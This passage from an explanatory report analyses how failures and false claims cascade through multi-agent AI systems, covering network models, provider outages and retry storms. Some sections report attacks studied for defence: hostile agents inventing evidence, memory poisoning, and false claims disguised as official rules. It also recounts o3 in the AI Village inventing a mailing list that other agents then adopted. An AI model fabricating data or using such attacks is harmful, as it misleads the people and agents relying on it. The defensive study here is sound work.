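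A similar margin is enough for the four gateways to survive the loss of one, because its calls spread evenly over the other three. In Motter and Lai's networks, however, most of a busy node's traffic can shift to a few nodes on the next-shortest paths. An operator therefore needs to know where the load will go when a component fails, as well as the average spare capacity.

The power grid of the western United States has 4,941 nodes, with fairly similar numbers of links. Attacks on the nodes with the most links did not set off large cascades, but attacks on the nodes with the most load did. Deleting one of these high-load nodes cut the largest connected part of the grid to less than half its size, even though every node could carry twice its normal load. Counting links would not have identified these nodes, because finding them required calculating the traffic through them.

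*Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) uses the same model but starts by deleting many nodes at once. Spare capacity keeps most of the network working if the attack is below a critical size. In a larger attack, the cascade continues until the network is destroyed, much as the gateways keep running after one loss but collapse after two.

In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter proposed a remedy that needs no extra capacity. Right after the first failure, the operator deliberately removes more nodes and links, chosen to reduce the load before it brings down the rest of the network. The gateway operator can similarly refuse some calls. If it turns away 30% of them after the second failure, the two surviving gateways run at 98% of capacity and the other 70% of calls get through. A group of agents could reduce its load by pausing some of its workers.

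### Networks that depend on each other

Cascades can also occur without overload when the nodes of two networks rely on each other. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) use the example of power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer for control, and each computer needs one particular station for electricity. They also assume that a node works only while it belongs to the largest connected part of its own network.

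Suppose some stations fail at random. The computers that depend on them lose power, which breaks the computer network into pieces, and every computer outside the largest piece stops working. The stations those computers controlled then fail too, which breaks up the power network further. Failures keep spreading back and forth between the two networks until no new ones occur or nothing is left. In the version of the paper published in 2010, Buldyrev and colleagues cite the blackout that hit much of Italy on 28 September 2003 as a real example, in which the shutdown of power stations caused parts of a communication network to fail.

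Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that a pair of random graphs, each with mean degree a, survives only if at least 2.4554/a of the nodes in one network remain after the first failure. With mean degree 4, that fraction is 61%, so the pair collapses when 39% of those nodes have failed. A single network of the same kind would withstand the loss of 75%.

The coupled pair also collapses more abruptly. In a single network, the largest part shrinks gradually to nothing as losses approach the threshold. In the coupled pair, about 31% of all nodes still work just before the threshold, and practically none do just after it. An operator who sees a third of the system working therefore has no sign that one more small failure will bring down the rest. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later work, describes this abrupt collapse as a general feature of interdependent networks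 and contrasts it with the gradual breakdown of isolated ones.

When networks depend on each other, hubs become a weakness even if failures are random. A hub in the power network may depend on a computer with only one or two links, and if that computer is cut off from its own network, the hub fails too. A wider spread of degrees makes this more common because, for a given mean degree, more links for hubs leave fewer for other nodes. In simulations with a mean degree of 4, Buldyrev and colleagues found that the wider the spread, the smaller the loss of nodes needed to bring down both networks.

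The research service can't fail in this way because its workers need the model provider but the provider doesn't need them, so damage can spread only from the provider to the workers. Back-and-forth failure becomes possible if, say, some agents maintain the servers that other agents run on, and those other agents issue the keys that the maintenance agents need. An engineer can look for such loops by following the dependency graph's arrows from any component and checking whether they lead back to it.

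### Are agent systems fragile because they have hubs?

These findings invite an argument about AI agents, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In an agent system, a few components have far more links than the rest.
2. A network with such hubs withstands random failures but falls apart when someone removes the hubs.
3. When the network falls apart, the system stops doing its job.
4. An attacker can find the hubs and disable them.
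5. So agent systems withstand accidents but are fragile to attack.

An imperfect map of the Internet undermines an attack on it, which is relevant to premise 4, but an attacker rarely needs a map to guess that a centralised group of agents has an orchestrator. The other three premises need more work.

Arguments for Premise 1 often rely on the idea that real networks are nearly always scale-free. Broido and Clauset tested this idea on nearly 1,000 networks from many fields in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018, journal version 2019). They found neither direct nor indirect evidence of scale-free structure in 43% of the data sets. The evidence was somewhat stronger in some biological and technological networks.

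The dispute over how common scale-free networks are is partly about definitions. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that the limited size of real networks can hide a scale-free pattern from standard statistical tests. The paper tests this by drawing smaller samples from each network and checking whether the degrees change with sample size as theory predicts, and many networks passed. It also cites work by Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed nodes with few links to depart from the pattern and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare.

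Who is right matters little for agent systems, because the threshold formula depends only on κ, which can be high without a power law. A centralised group of agents has a hub because somebody designed it with an orchestrator. The structure is less certain in the unplanned groups that Reid and colleagues found in companies. An operator would have to measure the links between those agents rather than rely on results from email or the web.

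### Hubs at the edge of the Internet

Premise 2 is false as a general statement. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) describes four small networks that have the same list of degrees, and so the same hubs, but are wired differently. In one, called SFnet, the hubs link to each other and form the core. In another, called HOTnet, the core is a ring of routers with few but fast links, and the hubs sit at the edge, where each gathers traffic from many users with slow connections.

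They measured how far hubs link to hubs by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of every link and adding up the products:

$$s = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} d_i\, d_j$$

SFnet scores 1.0 and HOTnet 0.34 as a share of the highest value possible with those degrees. Doyle and colleagues then gave the routers realistic limits on how much traffic they can handle. SFnet could carry 4.89 billion bits per second and HOTnet 576 billion, over a hundred times as much, because SFnet's hubs filled up while the rest of its capacity sat idle. When they deleted the worst-case routers one by one, SFnet proved fragile and HOTnet did not. Even after heavy damage, HOTnet carried more traffic than SFnet did intact. A low score alone doesn't ensure good performance, since a third network, a badly designed chain, scored 0.33 and performed poorly.

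They argue that the real Internet's routers are arranged much more like HOTnet. A router can process only so many packets a second, so one with very many links can give each of them little capacity. Long cables are expensive, so it makes sense to build few of them and make them fast. Abilene, an academic network whose exact plan was public, had a core of routers in eleven American cities, none of them hubs. Networks like this are extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so models that wire nodes at random miss them. Randomly rewiring HOTnet quickly ruined its performance, even though every node kept the same number of links.

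This refutes the claim that removing a few highly connected routers would break up the Internet. It also casts doubt on the 16% for routers in the table, since Doyle and colleagues suspect that many measured router maps are misleading. It doesn't directly refute the 3% that Albert and colleagues found, because their map shows links between organisations' networks rather than between individual routers. But their method also leaves out capacity and any links missing from the map.

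Agent systems can also have harmless hubs. An agent that sends a finished report to fifty subscribers has more links than the orchestrator, but if it fails, the report still exists and someone can email it. A fault tree's cut sets identify the dangerous hubs more directly than a count of links does.

### Connected but not working

Premise 3 says that a system stops when its network falls apart, and the argument also takes for granted that a connected system works. Neither holds reliably. In the research service, counting direct messages only, the size of the largest connected part is a poor predictor of whether customers get their reports:

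| What fails | Agents in the largest connected part, out of 13 | Does the service still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Four workers | 9 | Yes |
| Five workers | 8 | No |
| The orchestrator | 1 | No |
| One search tool | 13 | Yes |
| The API key | 13 | No |

Losing the key stops a group even when all its agents are still connected. Conversely, twelve agents that each handle a separate customer's question could lose every link between them and still answer all twelve.

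Most network models treat nodes as interchangeable apart from their links. The workers in the research service nearly are, but many agent systems assign fixed roles. When Lee and colleagues terminated agents at random in MetaGPT, most of its tasks failed. The claim that agent systems withstand random failures depends on their nodes being interchangeable, so it does not hold when roles are fixed.

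Size is another obstacle. Cohen and colleagues' estimate for the Internet relies on its millions of nodes, because larger scale-free networks have larger hubs. With γ = 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, κ is roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. The threshold for random loss is then 99% for a million nodes, 89% for a thousand and only about 73% for a hundred. The approximation is rougher for smaller networks, but the threshold clearly falls as they shrink. Hubs would therefore protect a group of a hundred agents from random loss far less than they protect the Internet.

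Thresholds are also less sharp in small systems. Buldyrev and colleagues note that chance variations shrink with the square root of the number of nodes. The variations are about 1% in a network of 10,000 and about 28% in a group of thirteen. Two groups of thirteen that lose the same number of agents may therefore fare differently, depending on which ones they lose. For a system this small, it is easier to list every component and work out what happens without it. The network results are more useful for large populations of agents that nobody has mapped completely.

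Finally, all these studies delete nodes, and a deleted node sends no more messages. Doyle and colleagues distinguish parts that "fail off", which disappear, from parts that are "failing on", which keep running and do harm. The Internet copes well with missing machines because its protocols allow for them, but worms, spam and floods of hostile traffic exploit the same mechanisms that make it robust. In the research service, a crashed worker uses up one spare, while a worker that keeps writing false notes into the shared store can mislead all the other agents. Extra links increase this harm because they let more agents read the false notes.

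## How errors spread through messages and shared memory

A worker in the research service misreads a table and notes that a factory makes 40,000 tonnes of cement a year, when the figure in the table is 4,000. A second worker uses the note to calculate the factory's market share. The orchestrator then puts the wrong market share in the customer's report, even though every component is running and every call succeeds.

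This is a content cascade, in which agent after agent adopts a false claim while every component keeps working. The formula for the research service counts only whether components are up, so it gives 0 during an outage but still gives 1 during a content cascade. Replacing a crashed worker restores the service, but a misled worker's replacement reads the same notes and may pick up the same error.

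Adoption is harder to detect than a crash. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say an agent has adopted a claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. By this definition, the second worker has adopted the cement figure even if it never repeats the number, while an agent that quotes the figure to reject it has not. They also distinguish false claims from claims that contradict the evidence the agent has. Checking the note against the table would catch the misreading but not a mistake in the table itself.

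### A model of a spreading claim

Xie and colleagues model a false claim as an infection spreading over the message graph. In their model, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, and coverage is the average of these probabilities over all agents. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to one particular reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a round, whether by checking, correcting itself or forgetting.

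Suppose agent i reads the output of several other agents. Each of these, agent j, holds the claim with probability s_j, so it passes the claim on with probability βs_j and fails to with probability 1 − βs_j. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$f_i(t) = 1 - \prod_{j \to i}\bigl(1 - \beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)$$

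If β is 0.3, an agent that reads from one agent holding the claim has a 30% chance of adopting it. If it reads from two, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The model treats the two sources as independent, even if the second is only repeating the first. An agent that can't see where the claim came from may do the same.

Agent i holds the claim in the next round if it held it already and didn't drop it, or if it didn't hold it and picked it up:

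$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1 - s_i(t)\bigr) f_i(t)$$

Early on, hardly any agent holds the claim, so every s is small. Then 1 − s_i is close to 1, and products of two small probabilities are small enough to ignore. The update becomes

$$s_i(t+1) \approx (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \beta \sum_{j \to i} s_j(t)$$

To find out whether this grows, write the message graph as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever agent i reads agent j and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), is the factor by which the sum over neighbours multiplies the errors once their pattern has settled. It works as an effective number of links per agent. Each round then multiplies the error by 1 − δ + βρ(A), which is above 1 if

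$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

If this condition holds, a small error grows. If it doesn't, agents drop the claim faster than they pass it on.

### The research service as a star and as a mesh

The direct messages in the research service form a star, with the orchestrator as its hub. The star's eigenvalue, ρ, comes from a pattern of errors that keeps its shape from round to round. In that pattern, the error levels each agent reads add up to ρ times its own level. The hub has an error level of x and each worker has a level of y. The hub reads twelve workers, so its total is 12y, and each worker reads only the hub, so its total is x. This gives 12y = ρx and x = ρy, so ρ² = 12 and ρ ≈ 3.46. In a full mesh of thirteen agents, each agent reads twelve others with the same error level as its own, so ρ is 12.

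If β = 0.005 and δ = 0.025, an error grows when ρ is above 0.025/0.005 = 5. These values are only for illustration, and this β is far below what Xie and colleagues measured.

| Layout | ρ | βρ | Change in a small error per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3.46 | 0.017 | × 0.992 | Halves about every 90 rounds |
| Full mesh | 12 | 0.060 | × 1.035 | Doubles about every 20 rounds |

However, the service is a star only in its direct messages. If the orchestrator and every worker read every note in the notes store, each of the thirteen agents takes in what the other twelve produce, so the service is the full mesh. An operator who calculated ρ from the log of direct messages would conclude that errors die out, even though they grow.

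### A chain with no way back

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. The graph has no loops, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts that no error can grow, however easily agents pass it on. But in the five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues tested, an inserted codeword reached a final coverage of 92%.

The eigenvalue describes long-run growth, which needs errors to circulate, but an error in a chain can do its damage in a single pass. With the fitted β of 0.92, if each agent has one chance to pass the error on, it has a 72% chance of reaching the fifth agent (0.92⁴), and later rounds offer more chances. The error eventually dies out, because agents drop it and nobody passes it back to them. But at the fitted recovery rate of 0.005, an agent keeps the error for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted only five rounds.

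Parks and Alharthi (2026) found a similar problem with a related eigenvalue in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Their agents updated a small record twelve times by fixed rules. The chain used one agent per step, the star used four agents whose proposals a judge combined, and the mesh used four agents that criticised each other's proposals and then voted. The eigenvalue ranked the chain as the most stable layout. But over 100 runs of each layout, the chain accumulated the most error, averaging 2,094 against 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

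The agents in these runs each made small mistakes on their own, with no planted errors, and in the chain the next agent started from the mistaken result. In the other layouts, combining four attempts at each step probably cancelled some of the mistakes. Those layouts also used at least four times as many model calls, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra calls. The runs tested only one small model on one task, so they are weak evidence about layouts in general, but they do show that a low eigenvalue doesn't make a pipeline safe.

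### Fitted values

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with twenty trials of each layout. They inserted a random codeword at one agent and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword.

| Layout | β | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised (star) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.82 |
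| Decentralised (full mesh) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 |

The decentralised group took longer than the centralised one to reach almost the same coverage, and its links were weaker. The eigenvalue doubles from 2 in a star of five agents to 4 in a mesh of five, but βρ rises only from 1.34 to 1.48 because β almost halves. One possible reason is that an agent reading four messages gives less weight to each. The thirteen-agent example keeps β fixed, so it exaggerates the difference between a star and a mesh.

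The close fit only weakly supports the model, since its two adjustable parameters had to match only four points on each curve. Recovery may also have been so rare because a meaningless codeword gives an agent nothing to disagree with. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of attacks that used meaningful false claims, β ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 and δ stayed at or below 0.02, but the fit was much looser. They describe their condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

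### Do more links help an error spread?

Whether extra links help an error spread depends on whether each new link adds exposure or only divides it up. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) analyses both cases with a model that also lets an agent reject a claim before repeating it. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, extra links make an error grow faster, as in the model above. If each sender instead splits a fixed total exposure among its readers, doubling the number of readers halves the exposure each one gets, and the threshold doesn't depend on the number of links.

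In a small experiment, Niu and colleagues connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 so that each agent had two, four or five neighbours, and planted a false answer at one of them. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours adopted it, respectively. That is one third of the neighbours each time, so more links meant more adopters because they exposed more agents. On the twelve tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the error reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five.

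A notes store is closer to the case of fixed exposure per link, because a worker writes its note once and every reader sees the whole note. Readers may still pay less attention to each note as the store fills up.

Links also carry correct information, so removing them can make agents less accurate. In an example by Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. If one in three exposed agents adopts a false claim, errors stay below the growth threshold as long as agents have no more than 24 neighbours, given the exposure per link that Niu and colleagues assume. If two in three adopt it, no number of neighbours both achieves 90% accuracy and keeps errors below the threshold. They also assume that the agents' answers are independent, which may well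 not be true of copies of one model.

In groups this small, crossing the threshold makes an outbreak more likely but not certain. Niu and colleagues simulated the 32-agent network and defined an outbreak as a false claim reaching at least seven agents. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours, which is below the threshold, and in 19.6% when each had 30, which is above it.

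### Errors that start at the hub

Xie and colleagues also tested six widely used agent frameworks, this time with a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, even though some groups included a reviewer. However, they had put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which that agent had good reason to trust.

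In separate tests, they inserted a false claim through ordinary messages. When the claim was stated plainly, it almost never reached the final product in most settings, but in one it did 47% of the time. When it was presented as an official rule or an urgent security matter, it got through in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. LangGraph, another framework with a star layout, was among the five, so the shape of the message graph doesn't determine the result. How a claim is presented and how a framework handles messages can matter more.

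In both star frameworks, a false claim reached 100% coverage when it started at the hub, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started at a worker. These ratios, about 10 and 6, are larger than the model predicts. For a star of one hub and three workers, the size used for these frameworks, the eigenvalue calculation makes an error at the hub only √3, or about 1.7, times as effective at the start as one at a worker. A likely explanation is that workers accept what a supervisor writes more readily than a supervisor accepts what they write, whereas the model uses the same β in both directions.

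The service therefore stops if the orchestrator does, but a running orchestrator can also keep one worker's mistake from reaching the others. If the orchestrator itself is misled, it spreads the false claim to all the workers at once.

### Screening messages between agents

A false claim is easiest to stop before the next agent reads it. Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts every message, splits it into claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence, for a rewrite. After a set number of failed rewrites, the program removes the claim and forwards the rest of the message.

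Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. In the mode that uses the fewest tokens (the word fragments in which model use is measured), the program forwards these claims labelled as uncertain. In the balanced mode, it verifies those from agents that summarise, combine or decide, and in the strict mode it verifies all of them. The researchers tested the three modes against plain and disguised false claims in one chain, one mesh and one star of agents, and compared them with other defences. The token counts below are per usable result without the false claim.

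| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Result free of it and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Screening, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Filter that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
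| Guard that checks message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The 89% average for the mode that uses the fewest tokens covers nine combinations of framework and attack. Three of those used plain claims, which are easy to stop, and without them the average drops to 86%. The mode's worst result was 58%, in LangGraph against claims presented as official rules. Strict mode raised that result to 85%, but on average it gained only five percentage points and used 2.7 times as many tokens.

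The last two defences in the table blocked many false claims but rarely left a usable result. A defence that handles each claim separately lets the rest of a message through when it blocks a false claim, which probably explains much of the difference.

Checking for false claims barely helped unless the program also blocked them or returned them for a rewrite. With checking alone, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. These runs also used nearly five times as many tokens as undefended ones.

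Screening didn't bring the groups below the growth threshold. In LangGraph, the cheapest screening mode cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. But the fitted recovery rate, δ, was zero with screening, so βρ was still above it, and the model predicts that the error would keep growing by about 12% a round. At that rate, the error takes about six rounds to double, so the work can finish before it spreads far. Screening might protect longer-running groups less.

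The program also needs a reference to check claims against. In these tests, it used GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A company whose agents research new questions may have no such reference. Because every message passes through the program, it would also be a new single point of failure. A false claim that got into its record of confirmed claims would gain credibility.

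### Errors that stay in memory

A shared store can carry an error between agents that never exchange a message, and it can keep the error after its author is gone. The model shows how much this matters. Suppose a false note sits in the notes store, and the twelve workers read it every round but don't influence each other in any other way. The note never recovers, so a worker without the claim always has a β chance of adopting it. The share of workers holding the claim settles where adoptions balance recoveries:

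$$\beta\,(1-s) = \delta s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\delta}$$

With β = 0.005 and δ = 0.025, s is one sixth. An error in the star dies out at these values, but the note keeps an average of two workers in error for as long as it stays in the store. Removing the worker that wrote the note does not stop this. Deleting the note lets the remaining error halve about every 27 rounds, unless a worker has written the claim back into the store.

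A case from 2025 shows how hard a remembered error can be to correct. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, several agents pursue a common goal. Each has its own computer and memory, but they all read the same group chat. Four of them were trying to organise an event for 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the OpenAI model o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one with a fitting name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts, although several people told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and collected the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

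In a message on the timeline of AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser told the agents that one of them had probably made up the data and that all of them had then recorded it in their memories. The claim had spread through the chat and stayed in the agents' memories, so there were four copies to correct instead of one. The empty file may have made the list seem more real. People corrected the claim only in chat, and the agents' own notes probably kept bringing it back. However, the group forgot about artwork that one agent had made for the event, and AI Digest was still trying to work out why some information stays and some disappears.

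Summaries can make old errors harder to question. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay that draws on the AI Village, notes that agents often catch a mistake within a session by checking their action logs. But after enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given. For the cement factory, the notes might still include the market share but not the table it was misread from.

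### Hostile agents and poisoned memory

The same features help an attacker. Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *MedSentry*, put five agents in the roles of medical experts and replaced one, chosen at random, with an agent instructed to invent evidence and citations. Another model scored the safety of the group's answers by the American Medical Association's ethical principles. After a single round of discussion, the scores had fallen as follows:

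| Layout | Fall in score, first 100 tokens of the answer | Fall in score, whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool that all agents read and write | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| Centralised | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Layers | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Decentralised | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The shared pool did worst, but this ranking depends on how long the agents talk. The fall in the centralised group's short-answer score grew to 17.2% by the third round, more than the shared pool lost at any point. Adding honest agents reduced the shared pool's fall from 13.2% with three agents to 8.8% with six. The decentralised group lost little throughout.

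Chen and colleagues added an enforcement agent that gives the others a personality questionnaire and then monitors what they write. It revokes a hostile agent's write access to the shared pool and deletes everything that agent has contributed. The deletion is necessary because blocking the agent alone would leave its false evidence in the pool. These measures brought the safety score back to within 2.4% of its level before the attack. Detection was probably easier than it would be in practice, because the hostile agent's instructions gave it the kind of personality that the questionnaire looks for.

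Memory poisoning means deliberately placing false information or hostile instructions in an agent's memory for use in later sessions. *SMSR* (2026) points out that if several customers share one memory store, one customer's interactions can affect the answers that all later customers receive. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) traced poisoned information through 155 long, multi-session tasks with five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, but the effect on what agents later did varied widely between memory systems.

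One defence is to inspect each record before storing it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested three common kinds of memory and found that existing defences can often stop records that are harmful in themselves. These defences miss records that look harmless alone but do damage when an agent retrieves them together, or when a later situation triggers them. Checking records again when they are used could catch these, but would add a check to every retrieval.

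Agents could also remember less. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), storing and retrieving information freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. A research service that stored only verified findings would be safer, but it would lose many half-finished leads that could have saved its workers time.

### Provenance and rollback

A claim's provenance is a record of who wrote it, when, and which sources and earlier notes it relied on. It helps a reader tell two independent findings from one finding that two agents have repeated. To purge an offender's entries from the pool, an enforcement agent also needs a record of who wrote each one.

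Labels written by the agents themselves are weak protection. In the AI Village, o3 invented a mailing list and a private alumni group to go with it, so it could have invented a source for the list too. The software that runs the agents can give better protection by recording which pages an agent opened and which notes it read. Such a record would have shown that no agent had opened a file with 93 contacts. It wouldn't have helped with the cement figure, because the worker opened the right table and then misread it. Catching that error requires comparing the note with its source.

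Comparing memories with each other is another way to find suspicious ones, but it works poorly for isolated facts. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one such defence looks for disagreement between lines of reasoning, and a memory that stores single facts has no lines of reasoning to compare. If only one note mentions the factory's output, nothing in the store contradicts it.

Rollback means returning a system to its state before the error. Sending a message back for a rewrite may not be enough, because other agents may already have used the claim. The simplest method is to restore an earlier copy of the store. Suppose the workers have added 400 notes since the last copy, and 30 of them depend on the cement figure. Restoring the copy removes the 30 but also destroys 370 good notes. The operator can delete only the false note and the 30 that depend on it if there is a complete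 provenance record, but otherwise has to guess which notes those are.

Cleaning the store isn't enough if workers still have the claim in their private files or in the text they are working from, because they can write it back. The operator therefore needs to pause the workers, clean both the store and the workers' own records, and only then restart them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes rollback as much harder in groups with shared memory than with a single agent, and these extra steps are one reason to believe it. The survey suggests dividing memory into partitions so that fewer agents can read any one entry. In the research service, each customer's question could have its own store. The false cement figure would then stay within one report, though workers on a later question about the same factory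 would have to look everything up again.

Rollback also can't change information already sent outside the system. If the orchestrator has sent the customer the wrong market share figure, restoring the notes won't correct the customer's copy, so someone has to send a correction.

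## Shared compute, model providers and tools

Even with accurate notes, the research service can deliver nothing, because its agents need the model provider to take any step and a search tool to look anything up. Outside services like these can stop or become overloaded, or their owners can withdraw them. The caller may see the same error in all three cases, but the right response differs. Callers can wait out a stoppage or switch to another service. During an overload, they should send fewer calls. After a withdrawal, waiting won't help because nobody is working to restore the service.

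### A missing address at AWS

Many of AWS's own services in Northern Virginia rely on the database DynamoDB. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a service's name into network addresses. Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB's DNS record for the region lost all its addresses, and the resulting disruption lasted more than fourteen hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the disruption to two copies of the same program interfering with each other. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan listing the addresses that DynamoDB should have. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans. They run in separate zones so that the others can continue if one fails. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it finished, another Enactor applied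 a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster Enactor, which was clearing out old plans, deleted that old plan, which removed all the addresses. After that, none of the three could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

The spare Enactors protected AWS against a crash, but they also made this fault possible, because all three Enactors wrote to the same records and could undo each other's work.

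AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Machines that customers were already renting kept running throughout, but launches of new ones didn't fully recover until 1:50 p.m. A group of AI agents on running machines could have carried on if it needed none of the affected services, while an orchestrator that rents a new machine for each worker might well have had no workers. This is inference, since AWS doesn't discuss AI agents. The "agents" who couldn't sign in to its Amazon Connect service were call-centre staff. The closest documented link to AI is SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, which Converge Digest lists among more than 75 affected services.

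### Outages at model providers

On 27 February 2026, calls to Gemini, Google's family of models, failed for about two hours. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) lists four products that the outage affected because they rely on Gemini, including the AI agent that handles Google Cloud's support requests.

Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), a copy of Google's fuller report, traces the outage to a safety filter that serves every Gemini model, rather than to the models themselves. After engineers changed the filter's settings, certain requests knocked out part of its capacity. All seven model versions in the report returned errors, so switching from a newer Gemini model to an older one kept as a spare would not have helped. A dependency graph that listed only the models would not have shown that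 they shared this filter.

According to OpenAI (2026), its outage of 23 July 2026 began during routine network maintenance by an infrastructure supplier, when the maintenance system removed routes from more devices than intended. ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API through which customers call OpenAI's models all returned errors. OpenAI began moving traffic to other regions after about an hour. Service recovered around 11:16 a.m., but then the supplier's automatic defence against floods of hostile traffic started dropping legitimate calls, and full recovery took another three hours. OpenAI doesn't say what triggered the defence, but one guess is that returning or rerouted traffic looked like an attack.

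These reports establish that agent products failed along with their providers, but not what happened inside any group of agents. An agent that had saved its notes could presumably resume where it left off. One interrupted while sending an email or booking a flight might have no record of whether the action had gone through.

### Rate limits and retries

Providers limit how much each customer can use. A rate limit caps calls or tokens over a short period such as a minute, and a quota is an allowance for a longer period or for some other resource. Suppose the research service's account allows 60 calls a minute, and its thirteen agents make four each, for a total of 52. If one worker gets stuck in a loop and makes twenty calls a minute, the total rises to 68, and the provider starts refusing calls from all thirteen agents. Adding four spare workers to protect against crashes has the same effect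 if each makes four calls a minute.

A provider that refuses a call for this reason usually returns error 429, "too many requests". Error 503 means that the service is unavailable. But the codes don't reliably show the cause. In Google's February outage, the same broken filter gave pay-as-you-go customers mostly 429 errors and customers with reserved capacity 503 errors. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's systems wrongly rejected Codex requests with 429 errors (OpenAI, 2026), so an operator who bought a larger quota in response would have wasted the money.

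Callers often react to an error by trying again. Suppose an agent's harness makes up to four attempts at each call. Each attempt goes through a client library that also tries up to four times, and each of the library's attempts goes through a gateway that does the same. If the provider is down, one call becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts. If it is only struggling, and each attempt fails independently with probability p, a caller with a maximum of n attempts makes this many on average:

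$$\frac{1-p^n}{1-p}$$

| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts with one layer (n = 4) | Average attempts with three layers (n = 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

Extra layers of retries hardly matter during minor faults. They add the most traffic when the provider is least able to handle it, and a retry storm can then develop.

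Retries have made real outages worse. In one OpenAI incident, a cloud provider took a copy of a database offline for scheduled maintenance, and the load on the remaining copies jumped. Internal services then retried their failed requests, which added more load, according to OpenAI. In another incident, OpenAI found that retries, caching and routing had amplified an overload in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. OpenAI attributed the added load in both cases to the behaviour of its own systems, so the claim that agents make such surges worse is an inference from how agents work.

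Agents may add more load after a failure than ordinary software does. Ordinary software repeats a failed request a few times and stops, but an agent can change its plan. A worker whose search has failed 64 times might split it into three narrower searches, which could produce 192 more attempts if each is retried as often. The orchestrator might also give the question to a second worker or launch helpers. Even a failed tool can add load to the model provider, because the agent has to call the model again to decide what to do next. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) compared this behaviour across nineteen scenarios. An agent of the common ReAct design, in which the model decides every step, used four model calls to process a refund when everything worked and nine when three tools were down. Both the tools and the model were mock versions, so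 these counts reflect the design of the loop more than real behaviour.

Most agents also limit their own load by waiting for one reply before making the next call, so thirteen such agents have at most thirteen calls in progress. They can exceed that limit if they make calls in parallel, launch helpers, or give up on slow calls that the provider is still processing.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

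An overload can continue after the original fault is gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure.

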